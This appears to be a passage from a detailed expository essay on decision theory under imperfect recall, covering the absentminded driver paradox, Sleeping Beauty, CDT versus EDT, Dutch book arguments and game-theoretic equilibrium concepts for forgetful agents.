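For example, suppose there are road signs at both exits and the payoff of the first exit is raised to 2. The plan "leave at the first exit, and continue at the second if I get there" is then worth 2. Changing only the choice at the first exit would lower this to 1, because the driver would end up at the motel. Changing only the choice at the second would make no difference, because he never arrives there. Yet changing both would give him 4. The plan still fails the test, because the test also applies at the second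 exit. If he were there, he would know it, and leaving would give him 4 instead of 1. Once he has changed that choice to leaving, continuing at the first exit is worth 4 as well.

The general argument works backwards in the same way. If some set of changes would improve a strategy, the agent can start with the latest one. Everything after it is the same in both strategies, so either the change helps by itself or he can drop it without making the strategy worse and move to the next latest. Eventually he reaches a single change that helps. Perfect recall ensures that all the points in an information set share the same record of his past acts, so his beliefs there do not depend on how he chose earlier. The driver's beliefs do depend on how he chose earlier, since q appears in 1/(1 + q).

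### Stuck selves

An agent with imperfect recall can pass the test with a poor strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure as the forgetful shooter, whose two picks must match. Suppose picking right both times is worth 2, picking left both times is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. If the shooter expects her second pick, just before she kicks, to be left, then picking right first would give her 0 instead of 1. At the second pick, she believes she picked left earlier, so right would again give her 0. She can't do better by changing either pick alone, so she stays at 1, even though changing both would give her 2.

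This can also happen to an absentminded driver who has the right coin available. dadadarren discusses an example from Aumann, Hart and Perry with three indistinguishable exits, paying 7, 0 and 22 in order, and a payoff of 2 for driving past them all. Continuing with probability p is worth

7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³

in the bar. The slope is zero at p = 7/30 and p = 1/2, and at p = 0 it is negative, so a driver who always leaves has no wish to continue. All three strategies pass the test. The best plan is p = 0, which is worth 7. The strategy p = 1/2 is a lower peak, worth 6.5, and p = 7/30 is the bottom of the valley between them, worth about 6.3. Small changes in either direction would improve a plan at the bottom of a valley, but the test looks only at the slope, which is zero there too.

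On the road, the driver cannot find the best plan by comparing action-stage values. For p = 1/2, he assigns probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to being at the first, second and third exits, and expects 50/7, or about 7.14. For p = 0, he is sure he is at the first exit and expects 7. The higher value for p = 1/2 does not give him a reason to prefer it.

Aumann and his co-authors reply that the driver is like one player in a game with several equilibria, who cannot choose an equilibrium by himself. The players have to coordinate, and because the driver is absentminded, he can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage. He chooses p = 0 then, and after that he has no reason to depart from it at any single choice on the road.

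dadadarren finds this ad hoc. People in a coordination game might well settle on the equilibrium that pays most, without any meeting beforehand, and by the action-stage figures that is p = 1/2. The objection would be strong if those figures measured what the driver takes home. But, as a commenter on the essay points out, they are averages over decision points, whereas he is paid once per trip. With p = 1/2 he makes 1.75 arrivals on an average trip, and the trips that reach the third exit, where he stands a good chance of 22, count three times. Per trip he gets 6.5. If he is to coordinate on the road at all, he should do so on the plan that pays best per trip, which is p = 0. That makes the choice of plan less arbitrary than dadadarren suggests, but it comes from the planning calculation and owes nothing to the test.

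### A driver without the right coin

If the original driver has no coin, deciding on either act again makes the other look better, so neither of his two plans passes, even though "always continue" is plainly the better one.

Proposition 3 does not help here, because its proof moves a tiny probability from one action to another and this driver can only switch completely. Giving him a fair coin that he may toss once at each exit does not help either. His best plan is then to toss it, which gives an expected payoff of 1.25, but the table shows that with q = 1/2 he would rather continue for certain.

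Aumann and his co-authors regard the case without randomising as not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that the paradox appears there in full strength. They argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, and that nothing guarantees the set includes a random device. Schwarz also thinks dismissing the case is inadequate. In practice, a driver with a fair coin can easily produce the missing probability by tossing it twice, starting again if both tosses are tails, and otherwise continuing on two of the three remaining outcomes. Still, one would expect an account of rational choice to guide a driver who really has only two options, and both fail this test.

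### Nothing to choose between

At q = 2/3, every choice at this exit is worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to prefer continuing with probability 2/3 to continuing for certain. If he thought his probability of continuing at the other exit was even slightly below 2/3, he should continue here for certain, and if it was slightly above, he should leave. Schwarz doubts that an indifferent driver can be certain of choosing 2/3 at the other exit. He also objects that the test does not rank the remaining coins, which matters to a driver who has lost his favourite one or has to pay for a replacement.

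In the bar, the driver can calculate that using a fair coin at both exits would lower the value of his plan from 4/3 to 5/4, a loss of 1/12. At an exit, if he holds the other choice fixed at 2/3, he calculates no loss. Using the coin only at the first exit makes his plan worth 1/3 less, and using it only at the second makes it worth 1/3 more. The second figure already accounts for his reaching the second exit on only two trips in three, so the two amounts cancel when he averages over his arrivals. The whole loss of 1/12 comes from the interaction between the two changes, −3 × (1/6)², which he misses if he considers one change at a time.

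Mixed equilibria generally have this feature. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, each player tosses fairly, although either side would do equally well against a fair opponent. Players avoid favouring one side because an opponent could exploit it. The driver has no opponent, so his reason to choose 2/3 most naturally comes from his plan. He settled on 2/3 in the bar because it was better than any alternative, and at the exit he finds no reason to change.

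Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why the driver should then use the test, when he could remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. The test requires a belief about which exit he is at, may pass several strategies and sometimes passes none, so it has little advantage over the planning calculation as a way to find a strategy. It is useful for answering the claim that rational choice at the exit conflicts with the plan. It shows that, when he can randomise freely, a driver who holds his other choice fixed can follow the plan without acting against his own estimate of what is best. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise concludes that he only seems to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

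### From one driver to several players

*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the single-choice test to games with more than one player. In its example, the driver is fleeing a policeman. The policeman can wait at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, and a camera at the second exit ensures that she is caught if she leaves there. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he gets −1. If she is caught, both get 0.

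Let p be the probability that she continues at an exit and r the probability that he waits at the first. Her chance of escape is p²r + (1 − p)(1 − r). For any given r, this curve bends upward in p, so her best plan is always to continue or always to leave. But if she does either for certain, the policeman waits where he will catch her, and she should then switch to the other. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, meaning no pair of them in which each player's whole strategy is a best reply to the other's.

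Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if each of a player's selves controls only one choice. They prove this for four versions of equilibrium, which correspond to standard solution concepts of increasing strictness and coincide with them under perfect recall. In the chase, it is an equilibrium for her to continue with probability 0.618 and for the policeman to wait at the first exit with probability 0.447. Neither he nor any one of her selves can then gain by changing, and she escapes with probability 0.382.

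As a plan, however, this is her worst reply to that policeman, because her curve bends upward and is lowest where its slope is zero. She would escape with probability 0.553 if she always left. Leaving every time also passes the single-choice test when he waits at the first exit. Driving past him once would not help her, because she would then leave at the second exit, in front of the camera. She would be certain to escape if she drove past both exits.

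Lambert and colleagues say their concepts are reasonable only to the extent that one accepts the underlying picture of decision making, and may be less relevant where a player has more control over her future actions. The concepts fit Isbell's organisation well. A dispatcher who decides alone whether to break a standing order cannot make the others break it too, and a firm whose dispatchers each check only their own decision can keep following a bad order. The fit is less clear for one person who will face the same question again with the same evidence.

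### Why should a change now be no guide to later conduct?

Aumann and his co-authors say a driver at one exit would need a "mysterious psychic process" to alter what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein respond by asking what psychic process leads a driver to believe that changing his action now is a single event and no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also ask why a rational person should behave as if he were made up of independent agents.

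A defender of the test can answer that the driver need not believe this. The driver supposes a change at this exit alone to find out what his act here would cause. An agent who follows CDT reasons in the same way when she assigns the same probability to her twin's declining, whatever she does. The driver does not predict that he will make the change. If his strategy passes the test, he does not make it, and his belief that he chooses the same way at both exits remains true.

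This answer will satisfy only those who already think an act should be judged by its effects. A driver who is certain he chooses the same probability at both exits gives no credence to the cases the test compares, in which p and q differ. If he judges an act by what he should expect given that he performs it, he has to change q whenever he changes p. Piccione and Rubinstein find each way of reasoning somewhat intuitive but regard neither as universally valid.

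## Letting the choice at the other node vary with this one

Even if the driver lets q change with p, he still needs a way to calculate what a choice is worth. If he is at the first exit, a new rule will also apply at the second. If he is at the second, the new rule can't affect what he did at the first, but it may still be evidence of what he did there, and so of how likely he was to get this far. Writers on the problem disagree about which of these connections to count and how, and their calculations put the probability of driving on at 4/9, about 0.53 or 2/3.

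### A new rule for the rest of the trip

Piccione and Rubinstein let the driver choose a rule for this exit and any exit still to come, while his belief about which exit he has reached stays as it was. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first exit. There, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, because the whole trip is still ahead. At the second exit it is worth 4 − 3p. Weighting the two gives

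α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

This peaks at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which equals 2/3 only if α = 1. So the driver keeps to his plan only if he is sure that he hasn't yet passed an exit, a belief that Piccione and Rubinstein find unreasonable. A driver who has been following the plan has α = 3/5. The value is then (8 + 6p − 9p²)/5, and the best p is 1/3. He expects 9/5 from this new rule and 8/5 from the old one. (The online notes to *Lost memories and useless coins* print 3p² in place of 9p², which would wrongly put the peak at 1.)

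The calculation suits a driver who carries his rule on a card and can rewrite it at an exit. Rewriting the card changes what he does later but not what he has already done, so even an agent who follows CDT could reason this way. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the agent can find no better strategy for the rest of the problem at any information set he reaches. They admit that this assumes he can commit to his later actions, and that expecting to do so is naive if he knows he may revise his plan again.

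The driver would revise his rule every time. If he switches to driving on with probability 1/3 at the first exit on every trip, he averages 1 per trip instead of the 9/5 he expects, because he calculated his 3/5 probability of being there by assuming that he drove past the first exit two times in three. Once he expects to use 1/3, his probability of being at the first exit rises to 3/4 and the best rule becomes 1/2. Expecting to use 1/2 changes his belief again, and the best rule becomes 5/12. In general, a driver who thinks he has been using q does best to switch to 2/3 − q/2. Each revision halves his distance from 4/9, where the best rule is the one he already believes he follows.

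Piccione and Rubinstein state this result as leaving with probability 5/9, and it is the only time-consistent strategy. Its expected payoff from the bar is 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the 4/3 the driver could have had.

The conflict can arise without coins. In another of their examples, the agent makes up to three moves and cannot tell the first two apart. Going left three times pays 1, going left once and then right twice pays 3, and everything else pays nothing. The best plan is always to go left. But at either of the first two moves, the agent thinks he is equally likely to be at each, and "right from now on" would pay 3 at the second move and 0 at the first, an average of 1.5. If he acted on this, he would turn right at the first move and get nothing. His original plan is action-optimal, because changing one move alone would never raise his payoff. It looks bad only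 when he treats his later choices as changing with his present one.

### The choice as evidence of where he is

Schwarz objects that Piccione and Rubinstein overlook a dependence. If the driver is certain that he uses the same coin at both exits, then choosing a coin now also tells him how likely he was to get past the first exit. His belief about where he is should vary with p as well, so 1/(1 + p) has to replace α:

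[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

The appendix to *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also considers this formula. Its slope has the same sign as 8 − 12p − 6p² and is zero at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. At that value the driver expects 1.67, compared with 1.60 at p = 2/3. But a driver who uses 0.53 at every exit averages only 1.28 per trip.

The formula goes wrong because it multiplies the planning value, 4p − 3p², by 2/(1 + p). This extra factor grows as p falls, so the formula favors values of p that take the driver to fewer exits. In 300 trips with p = 2/3, he earns 400 points and arrives at an exit 500 times. He earns all the points on trips that take him past the first exit, and the formula counts them twice, once at each exit, giving 800/500 = 1.6. With p = 0.53, he earns only about 383 points, but he arrives at an exit only about 458 times, so the formula's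 average per arrival rises to 1.67.

The double-counting objection is that the formula counts a trip through both exits twice. Such a trip contributes two arrivals to the driver's belief about where he is, and at each arrival he credits his rule with the payoff of the entire trip. Aumann, Hart and Perry object instead that setting q = p treats the present choice as if it controlled the other one. A driver can reject their objection and still accept the double-counting one. He would then keep q = p and look for the mistake in his belief about where he is.

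### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know that question from a problem Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

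Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of Beauty's wakings would follow heads. Elga's argument uses only a single run. On tails, Beauty has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. If someone told her it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Her three possible situations (Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails) are therefore equally likely.

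Halfers answer 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once. She learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes, so she has no reason to change her mind. David Lewis defended this view in 2001. He gave Monday with heads a probability of 1/2 and the other two situations 1/4 each.

The driver who decides by tossing a fair coin is in almost the same position. He reaches one exit if the first toss has him leave, and two if it has him continue. Schwarz remarks that an example in Piccione and Rubinstein's own paper has the structure of Elga's problem.

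| | At the first exit, about to leave | At the first exit, about to continue | At the second exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halving | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The visit-frequency belief is therefore the same as thirding. It gives the driver a 2/3 probability of being at the first exit, while halving gives 3/4.

### Keeping each trip at its original probability

For a general p, halving is the rule that Piccione and Rubinstein call Z-consistency. The driver keeps each complete trip at its original probability and divides p, the share of trips that go past the first exit, equally between the two exits. So he puts the probability of being at the first exit at

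(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

If he also follows EDT, he values a coin by its payoff on each complete trip. The trips have the same probabilities as they did when he was in the bar, so the expected payoff is again 4p − 3p² and the best p is 2/3. Schwarz concludes in a 2008 draft that the driver faces no paradox if he is a halfer.

The agreement has an awkward consequence. Suppose the driver uses the 2/3 coin and somebody tells him that he is at the first exit. He had given probability 2/3 to being there, split equally between trips on which he leaves and trips on which he continues. If he updates in the ordinary way, he must now give probability 1/2 to continuing on the toss he is about to make, though he knows that the coin lands that way two times in three. In general, if the coin has probability p of landing on "continue", he expects to continue past the first exit with probability p/(2 −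 p). Lewis accepted the same consequence for Beauty. When she learns that it is Monday, she raises her probability of heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

The driver can't avoid this by adopting the halfer's belief about where he is while still expecting the coin to follow its stated odds. The value of a coin then becomes 6p − 6.5p² + 1.5p³, which peaks near 0.58, so he still departs from his plan. Other halfers, called double halfers, say that Beauty should still give heads 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. This avoids the odd prediction about the coin but requires giving up the usual rule for learning from evidence.

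Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against Lewis's position using principles that its defenders accept. Suppose Beauty dreams, and while dreaming she gives heads a probability of 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she learns that they have woken her today, which is less likely if the coin landed heads, so her probability for heads falls below 1/2. With two further assumptions about her beliefs in the dream, Ackermans reaches the thirder's answer. The argument works only against halfers who update on evidence of this kind.

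### Two decision theories and two beliefs

The driver can combine either decision theory with either belief. *Lost memories and useless coins* finds that each of the four combinations leads to a different solution. The table gives the results for a driver who can choose any coin. The entry for CDT with halving follows the calculation in the 2008 draft.

| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3 is stable, and every coin then looks worth 8/5 | No coin is stable |
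| EDT | About 0.53, with an expected payoff of 1.67 | 2/3, with an expected payoff of 4/3 |

CDT with thirding is the single-choice test of Aumann and his colleagues. It agrees with EDT with halving on the best coin, but only EDT with halving gives every other coin the value it has in the bar. Schwarz takes this as a reason to prefer the halfer's calculation. He also mistakenly claims in the draft that the single-choice test has no solution if the first exit pays 1. The slope is then (3 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is zero at q = 1/2, and this is also the best plan.

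Under CDT with halving, a driver who holds his belief about q fixed never finds a stable choice, because whatever he settles on, he then prefers something else. The factor p/(2 − p) curves upward, so one of the two extremes always looks best to him. He wants to continue for certain when q is below about 0.743 and to leave for certain when it is above that. If he instead trusts the coin's stated bias at the first exit, his valuation becomes a straight line and 0.743 is stable, with a value of 1.32 per trip.

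In the draft, Schwarz points out that q stands for the coin the driver would choose at any intersection, including the one he is at now. His choice here affects that coin, so even an agent who follows CDT should not hold q fixed. But the driver can still split q into the coin he chooses here and the coin he chooses elsewhere, and the original disagreement then returns for the second coin. Schwarz raises this possibility and answers that the driver should discard every case in which the two coins differ, because he is certain they are the same.

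EDT has a clear advantage when the driver has no coin. If he leaves, he should expect to be at the first exit and get 0. If he continues, he should expect to pass both exits and get 1. Both beliefs give these figures, so he continues, as he planned. CDT gives him no such guidance. Let c be his probability that he continues. If he is certain that he acts the same way at both exits, then under the probabilities in *Lost memories and useless coins*, continuing is worth 4 − 3c and leaving is worth 2c. These values are equal only at c = 4/5.

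### Bets on the road

Several authors have tried to determine the right belief by asking which agents a bookmaker could exploit. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example against halving. Chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and he then makes one stop on the left route or two indistinguishable stops on the right. At every stop, a bookmaker offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if he is on the left and loses him $1 if he is on the right. A halfer gives the left route probability 1/2 at each stop, so he expects to gain 5 cents from each bet and accepts. But he bets twice when he goes right and loses $2, so on average he loses 45 cents per journey.

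This assumes that he evaluates one bet at a time. If he follows EDT, he expects to accept at both stops whenever he accepts at one. He therefore sees an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, and turns the bet down.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock proposed one against halfers in 2004, and Rachael Briggs later added one against thirders who follow EDT. In the table, Beauty takes one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes, and the small inducement in both schemes is $1.

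| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −$13 | +$16 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each waking | +$11 | −$9 |
| Briggs's Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Briggs's bet at each waking | −$19 | +$6 |

Because she takes the waking bet twice on tails, she loses $2 on either pair however the coin lands. A halfer who follows CDT accepts Hitchcock's waking bet, since she expects to gain (11 − 9)/2 = 1 dollar. A halfer who follows EDT declines it because she counts the loss on tails as $18. A thirder who follows EDT accepts Briggs's waking bet, since she counts the gain on tails as $12 and expects to gain −19/3 + 24/3 = 5/3 dollars. A thirder who follows CDT declines it because she counts the gain on tails as only $6.

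Briggs concludes that halfers should follow EDT and thirders CDT, and proves that an agent with either pairing is safe from Dutch books under some modest assumptions. The pairings work because Beauty should count both wakings when she evaluates a bet that she will take at both. A thirder who follows CDT does this in her probabilities, and a halfer who follows EDT does it in the stakes. A thirder who follows EDT does it in both, which is the same double counting that leads the driver to 0.53, and a halfer who follows CDT does it in neither.

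The bookmaker must not know more than Beauty. The logician and computer scientist Joseph Halpern offered a Dutch book against thirders in which the bookmaker sells the second bet on Monday only. But if Beauty understands the scheme, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she declines. Hitchcock's bookmaker avoids this by sleeping and waking when she does.

Nobody is trying to exploit the passenger who is offered $30 lottery tickets, but he can still miss a good investment if he is a halfer who follows CDT. A thirder gives the $100 prize a probability of 1/3, expects a profit of $3.33 per ticket and buys. The halfer gives it 1/4 and doesn't buy, although buying at every intersection earns an average of $5 per trip. The problem is additive because each purchase contributes its own amount to the total, whatever the passenger does at the other intersection. Conitzer's *Can rational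 choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that in all additive problems, a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest payoff available as judged from the start, while a halfer sometimes does not.

### Do losing bets show a mistake?

Some philosophers doubt that such bets can settle the matter. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a post on Schwarz's website, argues that Beauty, at least if she is a halfer, need not be irrational just because a bookmaker can exploit her. Similarly, anyone who agrees with Lewis about the twins already accepts that it is rational to take the thousand dollars, even though agents who take it usually end up much poorer than those who decline. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* argues that the thirders' answer fits within ordinary Bayesian reasoning once we represent the problem correctly, and that this explains why Dutch books don't threaten it.

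EDT and halving face a more direct difficulty. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) presents a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which agents who follow EDT accept a Dutch book whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires an agent's act to be evidence of what she does at points where her information is different but "symmetric".

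The driver's radio, which plays a waltz and a tango in an unknown order, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose he is certain to choose the same coin whichever tune he hears, and he hears a waltz. This rules out the half of the short trips on which he hears a tango at the first exit, but none of the long trips. A halfer who updates on what he has heard now weights short and long trips in the ratio (1 − p) to 2p, as a thirder does. Hearing a tango would have had the same effect. If he then treats his choice as settling what he does at both exits, his valuation becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is again highest at p ≈ 0.53.

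A halfer can resist by denying that his choice on hearing a waltz is evidence about his choice on hearing a tango, but that is hard to maintain if he reasons the same way about both. Briggs, too, regards this sensitivity to trivial detail as a reason to prefer thirding. It is the only argument in Briggs's comparison that doesn't depend on first choosing between CDT and EDT.

### A defence of 0.53

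The philosopher Silvia Milano and the game theorist Andrés Perea think the driver should use 0.53 on the road, even though 2/3 is the best plan in the bar. They reject the assumption, shared by most others, that the driver learns nothing when he comes to an exit.

Their model divides each of the three possible trips into an earlier and a later period. Before the driver looks at the road, he regards both periods of a given trip as equally likely to be the present. When he sees an exit, he can rule out one of the six possibilities, that he already turned off at the first exit and is now in the disastrous area. Ordinary updating on the other five gives a probability of 1/(1 + p) for being at the first exit and a value of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) for a coin. They also defend letting the choice at the other exit vary with the choice at this one, on the ground that the same person reasons at both.

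Milano and Perea support the result with a theorem about sure-loss bets. The driver can bet in the bar, and again at every exit he reaches, on whether he gets past the first exit. He avoids a sure loss if and only if the odds he gives on the road are double the odds he gives in the bar. A driver who uses their updating rule meets this condition, but a halfer doesn't. They conclude that only their solution protects him from a sure loss.

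The theorem constrains only how the driver's belief on the road should relate to his belief in the bar, not which coin he should use. In the bar, a driver who keeps to 2/3 gives odds of 2 to 1 on getting past the first exit. On the road, if he uses thirding, he gives odds of 4 to 1 on getting past it, so he is just as safe as a driver who uses 0.53.

The theorem also assumes that he evaluates each bet on the road separately, because he has no immediate control over whether he bets at the other exit. But when he chooses a coin, Milano and Perea have him assume that his choice at the other exit changes too. If he reasoned that way about bets as well, he would be a thirder who follows EDT, and he would accept Briggs's bets and be sure to lose money. With a fair coin, leaving at the first exit corresponds to heads and getting past it to tails.

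Schwarz's draft mentions that a simpler way to take money from such a driver is to charge him for changing coins. In the bar, he values the 2/3 coin at 0.058 more than the 0.53 coin, so he will pay a little to swap the 0.53 coin for it. At the first exit, he values the 0.53 coin at 0.070 more, so he will pay a little to swap back. He ends the night with his original coin and less money. He can avoid this if he foresees in the bar that he will swap back, but then he has to accept an average of 1.28 per trip when 1.33 was available.

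Milano and Perea don't deny that the driver would do better if he were bound to a choice while still in the bar. They say that he cannot rationally commit himself to either probability, because he would regret a commitment to 2/3 once he reached an exit, and a commitment to 0.53 makes no sense beforehand. If he must fix a coin's bias in advance and cannot change it, he should choose 2/3, but in their view this makes him a passenger. However, the regret they describe comes from the calculation that critics accuse of double counting, and a driver who counts each trip once has no reason to regret committing to 2/3.

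### Matching the plan from within

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* builds on work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on whether an agent who chooses from within a problem can match the best plan. It turns the two successful pairings into general tests. The CDT test is the single-choice test with thirding. The EDT test uses a form of double halving, and the agent considers changing his rule for the whole information set while keeping his rules at all other information sets fixed. The best plan passes both tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise uses CDT and a matching belief system to handle absentminded agents.

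More than one strategy can pass the test for CDT. The driver with three exits does best to leave every time, but continuing with probability 1/2 also passes. That strategy fails the test for EDT. The driver has only one information set, so changing his rule there changes his entire plan, and only the best plan passes. If he follows EDT with thirding, however, he prefers to continue with a probability very close to 1/2.

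EDT loses this advantage when the agent has several information sets. The forgetful shooter can still get stuck on picking left twice, because her two picks belong to different information sets and she holds one fixed while she considers the other. The tests for CDT and EDT coincide when there is no absentmindedness, as in her case, so neither helps her. To reach the better plan, she would have to let her choice in one situation vary with her choice in another, distinguishable situation.

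Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how much an agent can achieve by keeping CDT and changing only her beliefs about where she is. They begin with Newcomb's problem. If the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by simulating her, she might suspect that she is the simulation, in which case turning down the thousand dollars causes the predictor to put a million in the box. Suppose she cares about what the real agent receives, and let s be the probability that she is the simulation. Declining then gains s × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − s) × $1,000, so CDT recommends declining if s exceeds 1/1001. If she is sure that she is not the simulation, s is 0 and CDT recommends taking the money.

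## What the agent would do next if it deviated now

Whenever the driver evaluates a departure from his plan, he assumes something about what he would do later if he departed now. There are three possibilities. His later choice may stay as planned, as it would if his hand had slipped on the wheel. It may change in the same way, because whatever led him to depart now will also affect his later choice. Or he may remember that he departed and choose in response. The driver can't do this last thing because he forgets each exit after passing it, but an agent that remembers its earlier choices can.

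### A deviation the agent will forget

Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2 raises the question without absentmindedness. Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call it the "match nature" game. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. He can then stop or go on. If he goes on, he forgets which way chance moved and has to pick left or right himself. The payoffs are:

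| | Stop | Go on and pick left | Go on and pick right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance moved left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Chance moved right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop if chance moves left, go on if it moves right, and then pick right. It is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3 on average. The reverse plan, going on only after left and then picking left, is worth 2.5. Stopping every time is worth 2, and going on every time is worth at most 0.5.

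Suppose the agent has adopted the best plan and chance moves left. He gets 2 if he stops, but 3 if he goes on and then picks left. The plan is not time consistent in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, because a different strategy for the rest of the problem now looks better. The reverse plan fails in the same way when chance moves right. Halpern and Pass observe that no single strategy looks best to the agent both after chance moves left and after it moves right.

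But going on is worth 3 only if he later picks left. If he still makes the later pick he planned, he picks right and loses 6.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, argues that the agent should expect to pick right. When she reaches the last choice, she won't have observed any departure from her plan, because the plan leads there whenever chance moves right. She will therefore believe she followed it and that chance moved right. Battigalli thinks this belief is part of what it means to have a plan. A deviation can succeed only if the agent has an option that changes what she will later believe, and in that case the tree should include that option.

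He finds the objection even more compelling when the agent is a team. Suppose one player sees chance's move and decides whether to continue, and a teammate makes the last choice. The first player can't tell her teammate about a new plan, so if she continues after chance moves left, her teammate will take this as a sign that chance moved right.

Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker requirement, constrained time consistency. An agent who considers a different act at one information set must expect to follow her original plan at every later set that the plan could have led to, but she may expect to do something else at sets the plan would never have reached. Every planning-optimal strategy meets this requirement. Under perfect recall, the requirement agrees with the ordinary definition of time consistency, because an agent who remembers departing from a definite plan arrives only at information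 sets that the plan ruled out, and she may expect to do something else at all of them.

Plans other than the best one can meet the requirement. The reverse plan does, because an agent who went on after right would expect to pick left and lose 2. She stays at 2.5 for the same reason the forgetful shooter can get stuck picking left twice.

The plan to always stop fails, though for a less convincing reason. It never leads to the last choice, so after chance moves left, the agent may imagine going on and picking left for 3. But if she did go on, her later self would know only that she had broken the plan. She couldn't tell from the tree whether she had broken it after left, hoping for 3, or after right, hoping for 4.

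Battigalli treats such hopes as the agent's attempts to signal a new plan to her later self, and he accepts that they are sometimes unjustified. In one of his examples, the agent can stop or go on in either of two ways, and if she goes on, her later self has to match the way she chose without seeing it. The later self can work out which way she chose if the other could never yield as high a payoff as stopping, but not if both ways offer the same payoff. Battigalli thinks a person is more likely to interpret her own earlier move correctly than a stranger's, but that this also depends on the payoffs.

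### Remembering the instruction but not the reason

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that Battigalli's requirement suits a team whose members have difficulty communicating, but they deny that it suits every forgetful agent. Their field officer could order the artillery to fire even though he couldn't describe the enemy's position. Similarly, they say, someone might receive a situation report too detailed to memorise and still remember what he concluded from it.

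If the agent in the match nature game can do this, he should continue whichever way chance moves and remember "pick left" or "pick right". He then averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, the same as he would get with a perfect memory. This is a problem for the reply, because the agent was supposed to have forgotten which way chance moved, yet he can work it out from the instruction he remembers.

In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern considers an agent who starts with the best plan and switches to the reverse plan whenever chance moves left. If the agent knows at the last choice which plan he is following, he also knows which way chance moved. Halpern asks why the two positions should then be in the same information set. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* repeats his conclusion that an agent may be able to distinguish nodes in the same information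 set.

The tree does not specify whether the agent can switch strategies or whether he keeps track of the one he is using. Halpern would have the modeller write down the agent's internal state at each moment, including anything he knows about his current strategy, and count switching as one of his actions. Halpern says this removes the inconsistency, whatever the agent can do or keep track of. An agent who can't switch keeps to the plan worth 3. An agent who can switch, but will later remember only his original plan, should also stop after left, because he would lose 6 by going on. An agent who can switch and will know that he has switched should go on, and his average payoff is 3.5.

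Battigalli and his critics are therefore describing agents with different memories. Battigalli's conclusion follows if the agent remembers his original plan but not any change to it, while Piccione and Rubinstein's follows if he remembers his latest decision.

An agent may also forget his plan altogether. With the payoffs in the table, he can recover it by working out the best plan again when he reaches the last choice. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after a right move so that picking left gives −6 and picking right gives 3, making the two sides symmetric. The best plan and its reverse are now both worth 2.5. If the agent can't remember which he chose and thinks both equally likely, either pick gives him an average of (3 − 6)/2 = −1.5. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop every time. He would then get 2, which is 0.5 less than if he remembered his plan, even though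 he can repeat all the reasoning that led to it.

In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) point out that an agent may rationally choose to forget if computation lowers its utility. Their own theory assumes that the agent commits to a strategy at the start and knows it from then on. This assumption is most natural for an agent that is choosing an algorithm and loses utility as the algorithm gets more complex, but they consider it problematic if the agent may reconsider along the way.

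### Causal and backtracking counterfactuals

Philosophers draw a related distinction between claims about what would happen if someone acted differently. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow, 2021) illustrates it with an example from Frank Jackson. You are standing on top of a high building with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live.

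Neither of us seems to have said anything false. I held fixed the absence of a net and asked what your jump would cause. You held fixed your wish to live and asked what must have happened beforehand for you to jump. My claim is a causal counterfactual, which holds fixed everything the supposed act does not influence. Yours is a backtracking counterfactual because it changes the past to fit the act.

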